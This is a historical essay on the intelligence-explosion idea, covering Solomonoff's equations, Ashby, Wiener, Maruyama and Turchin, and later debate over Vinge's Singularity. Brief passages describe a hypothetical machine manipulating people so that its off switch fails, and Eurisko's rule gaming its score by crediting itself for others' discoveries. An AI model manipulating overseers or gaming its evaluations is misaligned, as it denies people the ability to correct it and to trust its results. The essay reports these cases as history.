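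|---|---|---|
| The same (*b* = 0) | 2 | 11.0 years |
| 1.41 times as much (*b* = 0.5) | 1.33 | 25.8 years |
| Twice as much (*b* = 1) | 1 | never; the community doubles about every 5.3 years in the long run |
| Eight times as much (*b* = 3) | 0.5 | never; slower than exponential |

The curve still reaches infinity in a finite time if research gets moderately harder, but not if each halving takes at least twice as much research as the last. Even then the machines keep improving, and in the third row the community is about twelve times its original size after twenty years. This threshold applies only when the budget is fixed. If the machines earned money that their owners spent on more machines, *R* would rise and the feedback would be stronger.

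Another objection is that researchers get in each other's way, so doubling their number does not double the pace. On its own, this only postpones the infinity. If research does not get harder, but doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, the time to reach infinity at *R* = 0.1 rises from 11 years to about 18. Solomonoff's second afterthought concerns the opposite effect, in which the parts of one machine cooperate unusually well and make the infinity arrive sooner.

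The history of computing up to 1985 gives some reason to think that *b* was above zero. Far more people worked on computers in 1985 than in 1956. If the pace of improvement had been proportional to their number, as the original equation requires, the halving time should have shrunk a lot, but Solomonoff used a steady four years. This suggests that each halving was taking more work. If the workforce doubled every eight years, for example, *b* would be 0.5 and the equations would still reach infinity. If it doubled every four years or faster, *b* would be at least 1 and they would not. Solomonoff gave no figures for how fast the workforce had grown.

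## What did cybernetics contribute to these ideas?

Solomonoff's equations describe a positive feedback loop, and cybernetics had made feedback a subject of its own. Before Good's 1965 paper, cyberneticists had described runaway feedback in general terms. They had also argued that a machine could solve problems its designer could not, and that a fast machine might do harm before anyone understood what it was doing. But Ashby, Wiener, Maruyama and Turchin, the cybernetic writers who came closest to Good, did not describe the central step in his argument, in which machines design better machines.

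### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) compared thinking with physical work. He noted that a workman had about a thousand horsepower available, though his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio for intelligence would give its user an IQ of a million. That number means little, since IQ scores compare people with one another, but Ashby was serious about the principle that intelligence could be amplified as physical power had been.

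Ashby started from the observation that answers are easy to produce. His example was the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol is chosen from a set of 50, 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby calculated that if a molecule's turns to the left or right count as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child might write it too, along with many false versions. The child becomes a mathematician by ceasing to write the false ones. On this view, getting an answer means selecting it from many possibilities.

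Ashby argued that a machine can amplify its designer's power to select. To the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, he replied that a medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. A stoker uses a little energy to shovel coal, and the burning coal supplies far more. Similarly, a gardener makes one small selection by choosing a sieve, and the sieve then separates thousands of stones from the soil.

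Ashby measured selection in bits. A choice among *N* equal possibilities is log₂ *N* bits, so a choice between two is one bit. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides which one to call, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The example also shows that bits are a poor measure of intelligence, since looking up a telephone number takes very little intelligence.

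To make a machine select, Ashby used equilibrium, a state in which a system stays as it is. He connected the system with the problem to a second system that keeps disturbing the first until it meets a chosen condition. The pair can come to rest only when both systems do, so if it ever does, the condition holds. The designer has to specify the condition but doesn't need to know which state will satisfy it.

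Ashby had already built a machine of this kind, the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that affected one another, and each box had a needle. When the needles did not settle at the centre, the machine switched its internal connections to another of about 300,000 combinations, which came from a table of random numbers. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would be stable.

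A smaller example shows the amplification. Suppose an engine has ten switches, each with two positions, and only one of the 1,024 settings makes it run smoothly. An engineer chooses a vibration gauge from a shelf of four gauges, which is a 2-bit selection. She connects it so that strong vibration resets all the switches at random, while smooth running leaves them alone. The switches eventually settle on the right setting, a 10-bit selection that she could not have made herself. The 2 bits don't include the work of designing the gauge, but she can use the same gauge on many engines.

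### Why one amplifier is not a runaway

The engineer ends up with a smooth-running engine but not a better device for finding settings. For a runaway increase in intelligence, an amplifier would have to select amplifiers, and someone would have to give it a test that only a better amplifier could pass. Lenat's Eurisko had trouble with this kind of test, when a worthless rule earned a high score by adding itself to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

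Even with a good test, random search needs 2ⁿ trials on average if one possibility in 2ⁿ is right. At a million trials a second, a 20-bit selection takes about a second, a 40-bit selection 13 days, and a 60-bit selection 36,500 years. A machine that runs twice as fast can make a selection only one bit larger in the same time.

Suppose each redesign doubles the machine's speed. If the next improvement is always one bit harder to find than the last, every redesign takes the same time and growth is exponential. If it is two bits harder, each redesign takes twice as long as the one before. The redesigns come faster and faster only if the difficulty rises by less than one bit each time. Ashby's principle holds in all three cases, so we cannot use it to determine whether an explosion would happen.

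Ashby knew that search time was the main objection to his method, and he devoted the second half of the paper to it. One of his calculations overstated the problem. He imagined ten chessmen on each side, each with six possible moves, and found that checking two moves by each player, at a million possibilities a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. But he had counted as if all ten men moved on every turn. A player moves only one, so there are about 60 choices a turn and 13 million sequences, which would take 13 seconds to check.

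Ashby's best answer was that many problems can be divided into parts. With a thousand components and a hundred possibilities for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to search. If a machine can test each component separately, it has only 100,000 possibilities to check, which takes a little over a day at one per second. Prior knowledge also narrows the search, as does testing possibilities in a model. Two astronomers, for example, located Neptune by calculation instead of sweeping the sky with a telescope. Ashby thought social and economic systems could probably be divided this way often enough for his method to work, but he conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately.

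Ashby's "intelligence amplifier" differed from what Vinge called intelligence amplification in 1993. Vinge meant mainly people made more capable by close links with computers. Ashby also wanted to put more intelligence at people's disposal, but his amplifier was a separate machine that worked without further guidance once its designer had switched it on. The similar wording does not show that Vinge took the idea from Ashby.

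### Wiener on speed and purpose

Ashby suggested using his amplifier on society. The designer might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would then reject one arrangement of society after another until it found one that met all three conditions. If the crime figures came from the police, it would stop just as readily at an arrangement in which the police no longer recorded violent crimes. Ashby did not discuss this possibility, but Wiener took up the general problem four years later.

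Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. An IBM program played draughts and used its past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not completely control them, even though they chose all the features.

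Wiener's argument required only that a machine be faster than people, not more intelligent. Even if people can understand everything a machine does, their criticism comes too late if understanding takes them longer than the machine takes to act. Wiener described this as a failure of feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because the nerves do not carry signals about where the limbs are. Similarly, being able to switch a machine off does not help people who learn too late that they have a reason to do so.

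Speed does the most harm when a machine has the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games could win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener compared these machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales. He concluded that people had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it", but he did not explain how they could be sure.

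In Good's 1970 scenario, the off switch fails because the machine understands people well enough to manipulate them, but in Wiener's bottle factory it can fail without any such understanding.

Wiener came closest to the idea of machine self-improvement in a passage on levels of learning. The simplest machines follow a fixed policy, and more advanced ones improve their policy through experience. He saw no definite limit to how many further levels people could build. He also attributed the brain's superiority to its ability "to modify itself into a new machine". But he did not suggest that a machine with this ability would improve faster and faster, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

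Later writers on AI risk share Wiener's concern about goals, but they may not have learned it from him. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes the "strong overlap" between his 1960 essay and that forum's discussions. The author's surprise suggests that the forum's writers had reached similar conclusions without the essay. Good had already written about the aims of machines in his 1959 report, so he did not get that concern from the essay.

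### Maruyama's second cybernetics

Magoroh Maruyama, a Japanese-born social scientist, complained that cyberneticists had studied systems that correct deviations, such as thermostats, and neglected those that amplify them. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, called the study of negative feedback the first cybernetics and the study of amplifying feedback the second. His account is the closest thing in cybernetics to a general theory of runaway processes.

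In one of his examples, a farmer settles at an arbitrary spot on a uniform plain. Other farmers join him, one of them opens a tool shop, and a village grows up around it. The village makes it easier to sell crops, which attracts more farms, and the village eventually becomes a city. A historian will find no feature of the land that explains the city's location, because the first farmer could have settled anywhere and the feedback would have made a city grow there.

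Maruyama gave a simple rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, and mark it plus if the two change in the same direction and minus if they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs amplifies change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it. In a growing city, for example:

- More people bring modernisation, modernisation attracts migrants, and migrants add to the population. There are no minus signs, so growth feeds on itself.
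- More people produce more rubbish, which breeds bacteria, which cause disease, which reduces the population. There is one minus sign, so this loop holds growth back.
- More people bring modernisation and therefore better sanitation, which reduces bacteria and so disease. Less disease means more people. There are two minus signs, so this loop also amplifies growth.

Good's argument fits the rule because better machines make better designers, which in turn make better machines, so both arrows are plus. But the signs show only the direction of each effect, not whether the gains from each redesign shrink or grow. Maruyama recognised this limit. He wrote that a whole system's behaviour depends on the strength of each of its loops, and his examples of amplification included compound interest, which grows exponentially but no faster.

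He also described how runaway growth can end. Investment increases capital, which allows more investment, but income tax takes more of the profits as they rise, until capital stops growing. World population stopped following von Foerster's curve in a similar way, once birth rates fell.

Maruyama's paper ends with a short passage on "a machine which invents". A machine that works by trial and error can go in any direction but is inefficient, while one that amplifies its first promising idea is efficient but keeps going in the same direction. He suggested combining the two methods, but did not propose that the machine should invent a better inventing machine.

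This theory also involves a kind of unpredictability, because an accident too small to notice can determine a city's location. But this differs from Vinge's claim because it would be true even in a world with no minds greater than human ones.

Maruyama wrote the paper as a direct reaction to Wiener. In a 1987 commentary, he recalled that he had felt "somewhat fed up" with the emphasis on counteracting change, and that ten American journals rejected the manuscript before *American Scientist* accepted it. He had published a more mathematical version in an Italian journal in 1960. Both versions appeared after Good's 1959 report, so Good did not take the idea of an explosion from them. By "second" Maruyama meant only a different kind of cybernetics. His term is easily confused with "second-order cybernetics", a later movement, started by von Foerster, that studies how observers affect what they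 observe.

### Turchin's metasystem transition

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, used cybernetics to describe the whole history of life and culture. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) explicitly credited the successes of cybernetics in modelling purposeful behaviour with making the book possible. A leading Soviet publisher had accepted the manuscript but dropped it after Turchin, who had defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973, came under attack for political reasons. The book first appeared in English, in New York.

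Its main idea is the metasystem transition, in which copies of a system, perhaps with variations, become parts of a larger system with a new mechanism that controls them. The standard example is the multicellular organism. Single cells could live alone, then some of them stayed together, and eventually nerves and hormones controlled millions of them. Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, a later restatement by Turchin and Cliff Joslyn, also counts cases with only one original system if a new level of control appears above it. They give the example of the stored-program computer, which does arithmetic like a mechanical calculator but also has a program that controls which arithmetic it does.

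Turchin expected the controlled parts to multiply rapidly after a transition. Once cells could cooperate, for instance, organisms grew to contain enormous numbers of them. Good's explosion, by contrast, is growth in the ability to design.

Solomonoff's milestones help show how a metasystem transition differs from a step in Good's process. If a manager program took charge of ten thousand copies of a human-level machine, that would be a metasystem transition, even if none of the copies ever improved. If one of those machines designed a better machine and was then scrapped, that would be a step in Good's process, but it would add no new level of control. The two can also occur together, for example if a manager program directs its copies to design their replacements.

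Turchin's transitions and Good's intelligence explosion also have different causes. In biology, Turchin's transitions happen without planning, through trial and error and natural selection. ISSS's *Metasystem Transition (Turchin)* quotes a later manifesto's claim that a transition cannot be directed solely by a system's internal logic and has to come from outside, "from above". In Good's argument, the machine itself designs the next machine.

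Turchin's treatment of tools is much closer to Good's ideas. In the chapter *From Step to Step*, he imagined a baby at the bottom of a giant staircase. For years it cannot climb the first step, but once it can, it can climb the whole staircase, because the other steps are no higher. He thought toolmaking worked the same way. People who had learned to make a tool could make a second tool to improve the first, and a third to improve the second, which eventually led to modern industry.

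In this account people do the climbing, and Turchin called the human being the "permanent moving force" of the production system. If machines took over that role, the staircase would illustrate Good's argument well, including its weak point. The baby reaches the top only because all the steps are the same height. If each step were higher than the last, the baby could keep climbing only as long as it grew fast enough. Turchin wrote that computers were giving industry the character of an "autonomous, self-controlling system", but he was describing automation and did not predict that machines would redesign themselves.

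### Who knew whom

Good's closest documented connection with cybernetics is the Ratio Club, a London dining club where young scientists discussed the subject. Wellcome Collection's *Bates, John A.V., and the Ratio Club* lists him as a member. The neurologist John Bates founded the club in 1949. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, quotes Ashby's journal entry about the first meeting, on 14 September: "no professors and only young people allowed in". Turing joined after that meeting.

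The club's members discussed whether machines could outdo the people who made them. In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", Ashby argued that a machine can, if it can learn from its own experience. According to Wellcome Collection's *Ashby, W R*, the club's papers include an exchange about it from May 1953. Good therefore belonged to a group that considered a question close to his own, but this does not establish that he took part in the exchange or got anything from it.

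The Ratio Club was already meeting by 1951, the year of Turing's warnings and of the book review that Good later cited. But Turing and Good had worked together during the war, several years before the club existed, so the club cannot explain how their ideas came to overlap. The written record is also thin. Holland and Husbands (2011) point out in *The origins of British cybernetics* that ideas from the American cybernetics meetings spread through published transcripts, while the Ratio Club had its effect through its members.

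It is also hard to tell where Good got his 1959 advice to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers. Turing had given Ashby much the same advice in November 1946, in a letter reproduced on ashby.info. He urged Ashby to experiment on the ACE, a computer Turing was designing, "instead of building a special machine". Ashby built the homeostat anyway. Good could have heard this view from Turing, but anyone who knew what a general-purpose computer could do might have reached it independently.

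The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored the American meetings, known as the Macy conferences, from 1946 to 1953, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. Von Foerster joined in 1949, soon after he emigrated from Austria, and edited the published proceedings. Ashby demonstrated the homeostat and met Wiener at the ninth conference in 1952, according to the University of Illinois Archives. Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois in 1958, and Ashby worked there from January 1961 until he retired in 1970, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903*.

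Ashby arrived two months after von Foerster published his population formula. Of the period's growth arguments, that formula is the most clearly connected to cybernetics, because a leading cyberneticist wrote it and its central assumption was positive feedback. But it did not involve an intelligent machine. Solomonoff's equations contain a similar square law, which need not have come from von Foerster, because two authors can reach the same equation independently if both assume that growth speeds up growth.

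## Was the intelligence explosion confused with cybernetics, or with progress in general?

Cybernetics and the intelligence explosion both rely on the idea of feedback, and a few people were involved in both, so readers could have confused the two. They could also have confused either one with the general advance of computers and automation. Finding out whether they did requires looking at what people wrote at the time.

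If everything in a forecast could come true without anyone ever creating a mind greater than a human one, it is a forecast of accelerating progress, whatever its author calls it. Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity both require such a mind.

### Stiegler's definition

The clearest example of the confusion is "The Gentle Seduction", a story by the American writer Marc Stiegler in the April 1989 issue of *Analog*. It credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a definition from the story that depends only on technology changing too fast for people to keep up, and does not mention greater-than-human intelligence.

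It doesn't require a curve that goes to infinity either. Suppose a person can learn to use ten new technologies a year, and the number that appear each year starts at one and doubles every decade. That number passes ten after about 33 years, although its growth is only exponential. The date also depends on the person. Someone who can learn five a year is overwhelmed a decade earlier, and someone whose capacity also doubles every decade is never overwhelmed. Vinge's condition, that a mind greater than any human mind exists, is the same for everybody.

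The speaker is a fictional character, and Stiegler may have understood Vinge better than the speaker does. Author Wars' *Hypermedia and the Singularity* lists a non-fiction article of that name by Stiegler in *Analog* for January 1989, three months before the story. Hypermedia are documents that link to one another, like the pages of the later World Wide Web. The title shows that Stiegler connected the Singularity with tools for handling information, but not how he defined the Singularity.

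Stiegler (1990), in *The Gentle Seduction*, reprinted the story and the article together. The publisher's description attributes humanity's transformation to nanotechnology and does not mention artificial intelligence. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, lists the story's inventions as headbands, microscopic robots, rejuvenation and immortality. The heroine worries about each breakthrough until she tries it, and then it no longer seems to matter. She copes step by step with a change that was supposed to be overwhelming.

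### Toffler's older idea

Stiegler's definition is closer to the work of the American journalist Alvin Toffler than to Good's. According to a 1970 notice in Kirkus Reviews, Toffler coined the term "future shock" in a magazine article in 1965, the year of Good's paper, and spent the next five years studying how people cope with change. In his introduction to the resulting book, quoted in the XPUB & Lens-Based wiki's *Future Shock*, he describes its subject as "what happens to people when they are overwhelmed by change".

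*Time* magazine profiled Toffler in August 1970. Gizmodo's *The Disease of the Future (1970)* reprints an extract from the profile, in which the cause of future shock is social change too fast "for most human beings to assimilate". This is very nearly Stiegler's Singularity, except that Stiegler's concerns technological change.

Toffler believed that a new force, which he called "the accelerative thrust", had entered history (Slaughter, 2001). In *Future Shock*, he described technology as the engine of this change and knowledge as its fuel. If new technology also helps people gain knowledge, the result is an amplifying loop of the kind Maruyama described, but people do all the work in it. Many of Toffler's examples were ordinary, such as paper wedding gowns, portable playgrounds and the growth of renting. He included a section on cyborgs, but the Kirkus reviewer thought Toffler found enough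 shock value in more immediate changes to everyday life. According to Erasmatazz's *Future Shock*, Toffler did not foresee the personal computer.

Toffler was not trying to describe an intelligence explosion, so it would be unfair to call him confused. The confusion arose later, when other people called an idea like his the "Singularity".

Later writers also applied the term "Singularity" to older ideas. In 1952 the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein published an essay, "Where To?", with a graph of human achievement. The line rose steeply from 1900 to 1950 and then split into four possible futures. One soon went flat, another slowed down, and the other two kept rising. Broderick (2012) writes that Heinlein was describing "the path toward Singularity", though Heinlein did not call it that. The graph may well describe the progress that would lead people to build a greater mind, but it does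 not show that they would build one.

### Good's machine among the microchips

Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, wrote about what Good called ultra-intelligent machines in *The Mighty Micro* (1979). The book was a forecast about the microprocessor, a chip that holds the central part of a computer. Evans expected self-driving cars that could not collide, robotic lawnmowers, doors that opened only to their owners' voices and a wristwatch that checked the wearer's heart. He thought machines with powers far greater than human ones would come eventually, but later than these inventions. According to the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*, he also predicted a 20-hour working week and retirement at fifty.

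The American edition appeared in 1980 as *The Micro Millennium*. Reason's review, *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, summarises the book's main argument, that the steam engine had amplified muscle power and caused the Industrial Revolution, and that the cheap microprocessor would amplify brain power and change society just as radically. Ashby had compared mental with physical power in much the same way in 1956, but his amplifier was a machine that selects answers, while Evans's was a mass-produced component.

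Evans listed the ultra-intelligent machine as a separate prediction, so he did not equate it with progress in microchips. But his readers could easily take evidence for the rest of the forecast as evidence for that prediction too. Hillary noted in a 1981 newspaper review, *In love with a computer*, that Evans finished the book in 1979 and that within a year computers had advanced so quickly that it needed a new edition. Evans died before he could complete the revision, and the revised version was already becoming outdated. This was good evidence that computers were improving fast, which made a robotic lawnmower more likely, but it did not show whether a machine could design a better machine than itself.

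Advertising for the American edition blurred the distinction further. The promotional text in Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* compares the book to *Future Shock* and promises "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems" alongside talking dolls and robots to cut the lawn. "Ultra-informed" is a much weaker word than "ultra-intelligent", because a machine could hold every fact in a library and still be unable to design anything.

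The magazine Creative Computing (1984) described the "fifth-generation" computers that several large projects were then trying to build. It expected them to start replacing human intelligence "at ever higher levels of abstraction", but it attributed their growing affordability to the semiconductor industry, not to machines that design their successors. Moravec's projections of computing power also relied on human engineers, though he went on to describe what machines might do after that.

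Good himself encouraged readers to see his machine as the next step in a series. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) divided computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and repeated Good's argument that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. Good argued that this machine would differ from all earlier ones because it could take over the work of designing the next, but someone who skimmed the paper might have supposed that it was simply one more generation.

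In 1979, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that scholars and the popular media kept announcing "still another computer revolution" (quoted in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, Issues in Science and Technology). He blamed a widespread belief that technological change was inevitable. His complaint applies to forecasts like Evans's, but much less to Good's intelligence explosion, which does not follow from a general faith in progress.

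### Condorcet's "intelligence explosion"

A magazine for AI researchers has also published the broad definition. *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) defines the hypothesis roughly as the claim that "accelerating knowledge and technological growth radically changes humanity". Prasad argues that, by this definition, the first person to model an intelligence explosion was Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in 1794.

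The model starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that a group votes on whether a statement is true, and that each member independently has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For three voters, that chance is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

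The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With *p* = 0.6, one voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 75 per cent for 11 voters and 98 per cent for 101.

Condorcet expected a feedback loop. Better decisions would improve education, which raises *p*, and health, which raises the number of voters. The larger, better-informed population would then make even better decisions. Prasad calls the approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity".

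This is a feedback loop, but the group's accuracy cannot explode. It is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the gains must shrink as the group improves. The first hundred extra voters in the example add 38 percentage points, and all further voters together can add only two. The theorem also assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If they all learned the same error from the same textbook, a larger majority would only repeat it. Knowledge and technology could keep growing after the group's accuracy levelled off, but the theorem does not show how fast.

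Condorcet also hoped that people's intellectual faculties might improve, perhaps because education would change the body as well as the mind. This is the closest he comes to Vinge, who counted biological improvement of the brain among the routes to greater-than-human intelligence. But ordinary people could carry out every step of the loop in the voting model without such improvement, so the model describes accelerating progress rather than an intelligence explosion.

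Prasad made his definition broad on purpose. He explains in a note that he is concerned with a "family of versions" rather than any particular one, and he refers readers to work that classifies them. But the broad definition makes Condorcet a predecessor of Good without showing that he had Good's main idea. It also leads Prasad to blend separate arguments. He credits Vinge's 1983 *Omni* piece with the claim that rapidly self-improving AI would approach a singularity, but its best-known passage requires only that people create greater intelligences, not that those intelligences improve themselves.

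Writers can treat the two names as synonyms without causing this problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also do, but they define both as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Better schools or faster chips alone would not meet their definition.

Other writers have continued to define the singularity by speed. Brand wrote in 1999 that the metaphor answers the question "What happens if our technology just keeps accelerating?" The *celebrating* page of Writings by Ray Kurzweil has a summary of his 2005 book on the singularity, which describes a period when technology changes so rapidly that human life transforms. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity* includes the view that advances will eventually come too fast for civilisation to keep up, because computers double in capability every twelve to eighteen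 months. This is Stiegler's definition with a constant doubling time.

### What happened to the word "cybernetics"?

Cybernetics was easy to associate with automatic machines from the start. In 1942 Wiener tried unsuccessfully to predict how a fighter pilot would dodge, so that an automatic gun could hit the aircraft. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes this work in a review of Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment*, Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines* and Claus Pias's *Cybernetics*.

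Public interest in cybernetics became a craze in the 1950s, according to *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, another review of Kline. New Books Network's *Ronald R. Kline, "The Cybernetics Moment"* notes that journalists often used cybernetic theories to explain computers. A newspaper reader could therefore have learned "cybernetics" as a name for computers and robots without learning anything about feedback.

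The British Society for Literature and Science's *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment* describes how cybernetics researchers resisted the reduction of their field to a science of robots and cyborgs, whose gloomy associations eventually dominated its public image. Social scientists were also enthusiastic about cybernetics, but ideas with exact meanings in engineering became vague when people applied them to whole societies. By the 1980s, in Kline's account, the word had shrunk to the all-purpose adjective "cyber".

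Meanwhile, cybernetics lost its standing. The Central Intelligence Agency helped create the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 because it feared a "cybernetics gap", but Issues in Science and Technology dates the field's decline to the end of the 1960s. Wiener died in 1964, and younger researchers were less sympathetic to his programme. Within computer science, artificial intelligence took the place of cybernetics. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), many advances that Wiener would have called cybernetics now count as artificial intelligence.

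The change of name was well under way by the early 1970s. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported that people generally called the subject "artificial intelligence", though he was not entirely happy with the term. He cited a view that the field began with a paper Turing wrote in 1947, a year before Wiener's book gave cybernetics its name. Outside the laboratories, "information" became the fashionable word. Margaret Thatcher proclaimed 1982 Information Technology Year in Britain, and Vinge first spoke of a technological singularity on his panel that year.

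### Was superintelligence called the next stage of cybernetics?

There is little evidence that people confused the intelligence explosion with the advance of cybernetics. No known text from the period explicitly equates the two, and the closest texts each lack an important part of the claim.

Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" imagines "a cybernetic ecology" in which machines free people from work and watch over them. The poem uses "cybernetic" in its loose, popular sense. The machines might be only as intelligent as a good automatic factory, and nothing suggests that they redesign themselves.

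The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem knew cybernetics and also imagined a self-improving machine. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes his *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the future of technology, as influenced by Wiener. Prasad points to his *Golem XIV* (1981), about a military computer that increases its own intelligence. But Lem's interest in both subjects doesn't show that he confused them. Turchin, who gave a cybernetic account of evolution, did not predict machines that redesign themselves.

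In English, the best candidate is *Micro man* (1982), by Gordon Pask, a leading British cyberneticist, and Susan Curran. Its subtitle connects computers with "the evolution of consciousness", and one chapter is called "Populations of computers". These phrases do not amount to Good's argument, because evolution might eventually produce a greater mind without any machine designing its successor. The book's cataloguing record lists it under computers, the brain, and "computers and civilization", but not under cybernetics, which also shows how far the old name had fallen out of use.

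Cybernetics and the intelligence explosion were in fashion at different times, which probably explains some of the lack of evidence that people confused them. Good published his best-known argument in 1965, only a few years before cybernetics declined, and Vinge's "singularity" reached print well after that. Some newspaper or popular magazine of the 1960s, where "cybernetics" often meant computers, may still have equated the two.

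A journalist who wrote that cybernetics would produce a superhuman machine would not necessarily have confused the two ideas, and might have been using "cybernetics" to mean what researchers later called artificial intelligence. It would be a mistake, however, to argue that the machine must be coming because factories were installing more thermostats and robots, since even a large number of thermostats could not design a better one.

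### Faster progress as a consequence

There is a good case that Good and Vinge were not confused. If machines could design better machines, technology would advance faster, so their arguments imply a period of very rapid change. In a 1962 endnote, Good defined "explosive" by the speed of scientific progress. Progress in computing might also allow people to build such a machine in the first place.

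Vinge described a sequence in which ordinary technological progress produces greater-than-human intelligence, which then speeds up progress. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his well-known essay, Vinge (1993) begins by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century. Two sentences later he identifies "the precise cause" of the coming change as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and elsewhere in the essay he argues that such intelligence would make progress much more rapid. In his 2005 slides, he began with the exponential improvement of computer hardware and said it would lead to intellect beyond the human level.

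Stiegler's speaker is therefore right that Vinge expected technology to change too fast for people to keep up. The mistake is to define the Singularity by that effect, because more engineers, bigger markets or better instruments can also cause it.

People who know the difference can still use the term broadly. According to Brand's summary of a 2004 talk, the novelist Bruce Sterling treated the singularity as a "hyper-acceleration of technology". Brand also reports Sterling's point that Vinge had based the idea on artificial intelligence surpassing humans, so Sterling evidently knew where the idea came from and chose a broader emphasis.

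## Why did later writers separate the intelligence explosion from accelerating progress?

Vinge separated the two ideas in 1993, when he commented on a conversation with von Neumann that Ulam had reported. Von Neumann had used the word "singularity", but Vinge thought he meant "normal progress" and not the creation of superhuman intellect. Vinge wrote that, for him, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

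Vinge explained the difference more fully in a 2001 interview with *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He agreed with von Neumann that technology could become so advanced that nobody could know what would follow, but they differed about the cause, which for Vinge was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". In notes for a talk in July 2010, he still described the Singularity in terms of creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, and added that people might become such creatures instead of building them.

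The 1993 essay is less consistent than these remarks suggest. Later in the essay, Vinge calls Good's idea of an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. A single greater mind that never improved on itself would fit the earlier description but not this one. Neither description would fit a world that merely had many new inventions.

### Stent's golden age

Vinge also described what he expected if nobody created a greater mind. He compared it with *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted the end of progress. In Vinge's version, computer hardware improves for some years and then levels off, because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. They are left with very powerful machines and "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

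A made-up example shows how design work could limit progress in chips. Suppose the complexity of a chip doubles every two years, each engineer becomes 20 per cent more productive every year, and a team of 100 can design today's chip. The team would have to grow to about 6,000 after 25 years and about 370,000 after 50. Long before that, the company would run out of engineers or money. Progress would then slow to the rate at which engineers become more productive, and it would stop only if their tools stopped improving.

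According to Vinge, Stent accepted on page 137 that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast. Both men could therefore expect rapid progress to end if human intelligence stayed as it was. On this view, a long acceleration might never lead to an intelligence explosion.

### The exchange of 1998

In 1998 the American economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from several writers on the future. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found at least three meanings of "the singularity", which he called verticality (extremely fast technological development), superintelligence and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom imagined that superintelligence arrived and technology advanced extremely fast, but the results turned out to be predictable. He asked whether people should then say that there had been no singularity,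 or that Vinge had been wrong about what a singularity was like. He considered this a question about words, but thought it worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

Bostrom also considered what would happen if people developed advanced nanotechnology but not superintelligence. Technology would progress very fast by the standards of the time, but humans would still have to design every complicated machine and medical instrument, which would take years. He did not think this would amount to a singularity, but he thought superintelligence without nanotechnology still might, even though the most extreme physical changes would have to wait.

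Hanson examined the claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster. People often imagined an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, with each improvement as hard as the last. On those assumptions its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date, as computer speed does in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. If each improvement is instead 1 per cent harder than the last, its intelligence grows only exponentially.

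Hanson thought the tasks would probably get harder. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. He inferred that the design problems had become harder as the engineers improved. He also rejected Vinge's fear that progress would halt without superintelligence, because groups of people already manage systems that no single person understands.

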